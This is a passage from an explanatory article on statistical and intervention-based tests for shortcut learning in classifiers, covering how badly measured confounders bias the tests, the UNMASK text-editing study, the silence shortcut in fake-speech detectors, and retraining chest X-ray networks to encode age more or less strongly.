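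Researchers have to set the maximum they will tolerate before anyone sees the results. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, a psychology study, preregistered limits of ±0.15. For a classifier, a clinical quantity such as a detection rate is easier to judge than a correlation. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) fit one logistic regression of positive predictions on age among patients and another among controls, then average the absolute slopes. A slope of −0.02 per year among patients multiplies the odds of detection by e^(−0.4) = 0.67 over 20 years. If the classifier detects 80% of patients aged 50, it detects about 73% of those aged 70, and a doctor can judge whether that drop is acceptable.

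As with the earlier tests, it is best to check patients and controls separately. Both groups have to pass, so the two checks need no correction for multiple testing. Even if both pass, a small correlation doesn't rule out a U-shaped dependence.

### Confounders measured badly or not at all

A test covers only the variables it includes, so a classifier can pass a test for reliance on age and still depend on the scanner. A rejection may also point to the wrong variable. If one hospital recorded most of the older people, the scores of a classifier that detects only the hospital will vary with age within each diagnosis. Holding the hospital fixed as well as the diagnosis would reveal this, but only if the data include each person's hospital. *DISCO* describes independence from the measured variables as the best achievable approximation when others are missing, unless the features contain usable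 proxies for the missing ones.

Measurement error affects the two main tests differently. In a test of R ⊥ A | Y, random error in the confounder makes dependence look weaker. If error makes up half the variance of the measured confounder within each diagnosis, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.21, and the test needs about twice as many people to detect it. This weakening also makes an equivalence test too lenient.

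In a test of R ⊥ Y | A, error creates false positives. Suppose a score reflects only the confounder, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and half the variance of the measured confounder is error. The measured version then has a correlation of 0.707 with the score and 0.424 with the outcome, and

ρ(R, Y | measured A) = (0.6 − 0.707 × 0.424) / √(0.5 × 0.82) = 0.47.

The partial correlation would be 0 if the true confounder were held fixed. Age is usually measured accurately, but smoking, income and head movement often aren't, and recording age in broad bands has a similar effect to measuring it badly. More data doesn't remove the bias from a noisy covariate, and Pfeuffer and colleagues found that this is also true of their method.

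Wrong diagnoses, like coarse ones, can make a score seem to rely on age when it does not. If a score reflects only the true disease and the recorded outcome contains the same amount of error, the partial correlation of score and age given the recorded outcome is also 0.47.

### Changing the input

Observational tests compare different people, who may differ in unrecorded ways. An intervention changes one property of an input and compares the classifier's output before and after. If someone could make a recording look like an older person's without altering the signs of disease, the severity-only classifier's score would not change, and the false alarm would disappear. For the suppressor, the answer depends on the edit, because changing X2 alone changes the score but changing age in both features does not.

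Text is fairly easy to edit, so researchers can remove a pattern to test whether a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns associated with the labels, such as negation words in contradictions. A language model rewrote examples to remove a pattern, a program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences hadn't changed. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 0.03 on average and a paired test was significant.

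An association in the training data does not reliably show what a model uses. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about 10 in the data, but neither model used it. Five patterns were common enough to test in one set of film reviews and eight in another, and BERT used none of them.

In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Correct responses to the other six could lower a model's average probability by up to 0.06, twice the 0.03 threshold, so an effect just above the threshold is weak evidence of reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava also warn that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. When several patterns occurred together, the edit removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

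*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* examined detectors of fake speech. In the training recordings, real and fake speech differed in the amount of silence. The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the fake test recordings. Adding it at the start raised one detector's detection cost, a weighted measure of errors, by more than 60 times its original value. For a detector whose training included random trimming of silence, the cost rose by no more than half.

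The contrast is smaller in absolute terms. The first detector's cost started at 0.004 and the second's at 0.203, and both ended between about 0.25 and 0.3. The first detector did depend on silence, but it was much better than the second on unaltered recordings and not clearly worse on altered ones. The detectors also analyse only about four seconds of audio, so adding silence at the start may have pushed speech out of that window. Adding silence at the end mostly avoids this problem but still raised the first detector's cost by more than 40 times its original value.

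An intervention must also leave the real signal intact. Removing low frequencies from all recordings worsened the performance of every detector, including those trained with trimming. The researchers concluded that the filter had also removed real evidence that speech was fake, so the result did not show that the detectors relied on a shortcut. The same problem arises when removing the effects of age from brain scans or data on how people walk, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the signal come from age and which from disease.

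### Retraining with more or less information about age

Brown and colleagues varied how strongly a network encoded age instead of editing its inputs. They used a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and added a second output that predicts age. During training, they scaled the signal from this output by positive values to strengthen the network's encoding of age, or by negative values to weaken it. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

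The table gives the Spearman correlation between each network's error in predicting age and its unfairness, which is measured by the average slope described earlier. A negative value means that networks that encoded more about age tended to be less fair.

| Training data | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Altered to widen the age gap between patients and others | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
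| Balanced for age | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A network could encode age without being unfair. Among networks that could predict age to within about 9 years, the average slope was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on the altered data. A test on the internal features alone could not have distinguished the two groups.

In a second application, a network that classified skin conditions encoded age and was much less sensitive to acne in older people. The correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not seem to be the cause of the lower sensitivity. Instead, acne may look different in older patients, or the labels may be less reliable. But the estimate is close to the −0.22 that counted as a detection for the original X-rays. Judging by the p-value, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to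 0.02, so the result doesn't settle whether shortcut learning was the cause.

The method requires the training data, a recorded confounder and enough computing power to train many networks. The settings must also produce networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode age, or the correlation means little. Like the tests over repeated data splits, the method evaluates a training procedure, so it can show that encoding age makes such networks less fair, but not how much one finished network relies on age.

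*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only two extra networks, one trained on the same task with balanced data and one trained to predict the confounder. The method ranks the regions of an image by their importance to each network, then checks whether the ranking for the network under test resembles the ranking for the network that predicts the confounder. This can locate a suspected shortcut that people can't see. However, the paper describes the evidence as correlational, and a network that used a region only to cancel the confounder could look like one that relied on the confounder for its predictions.
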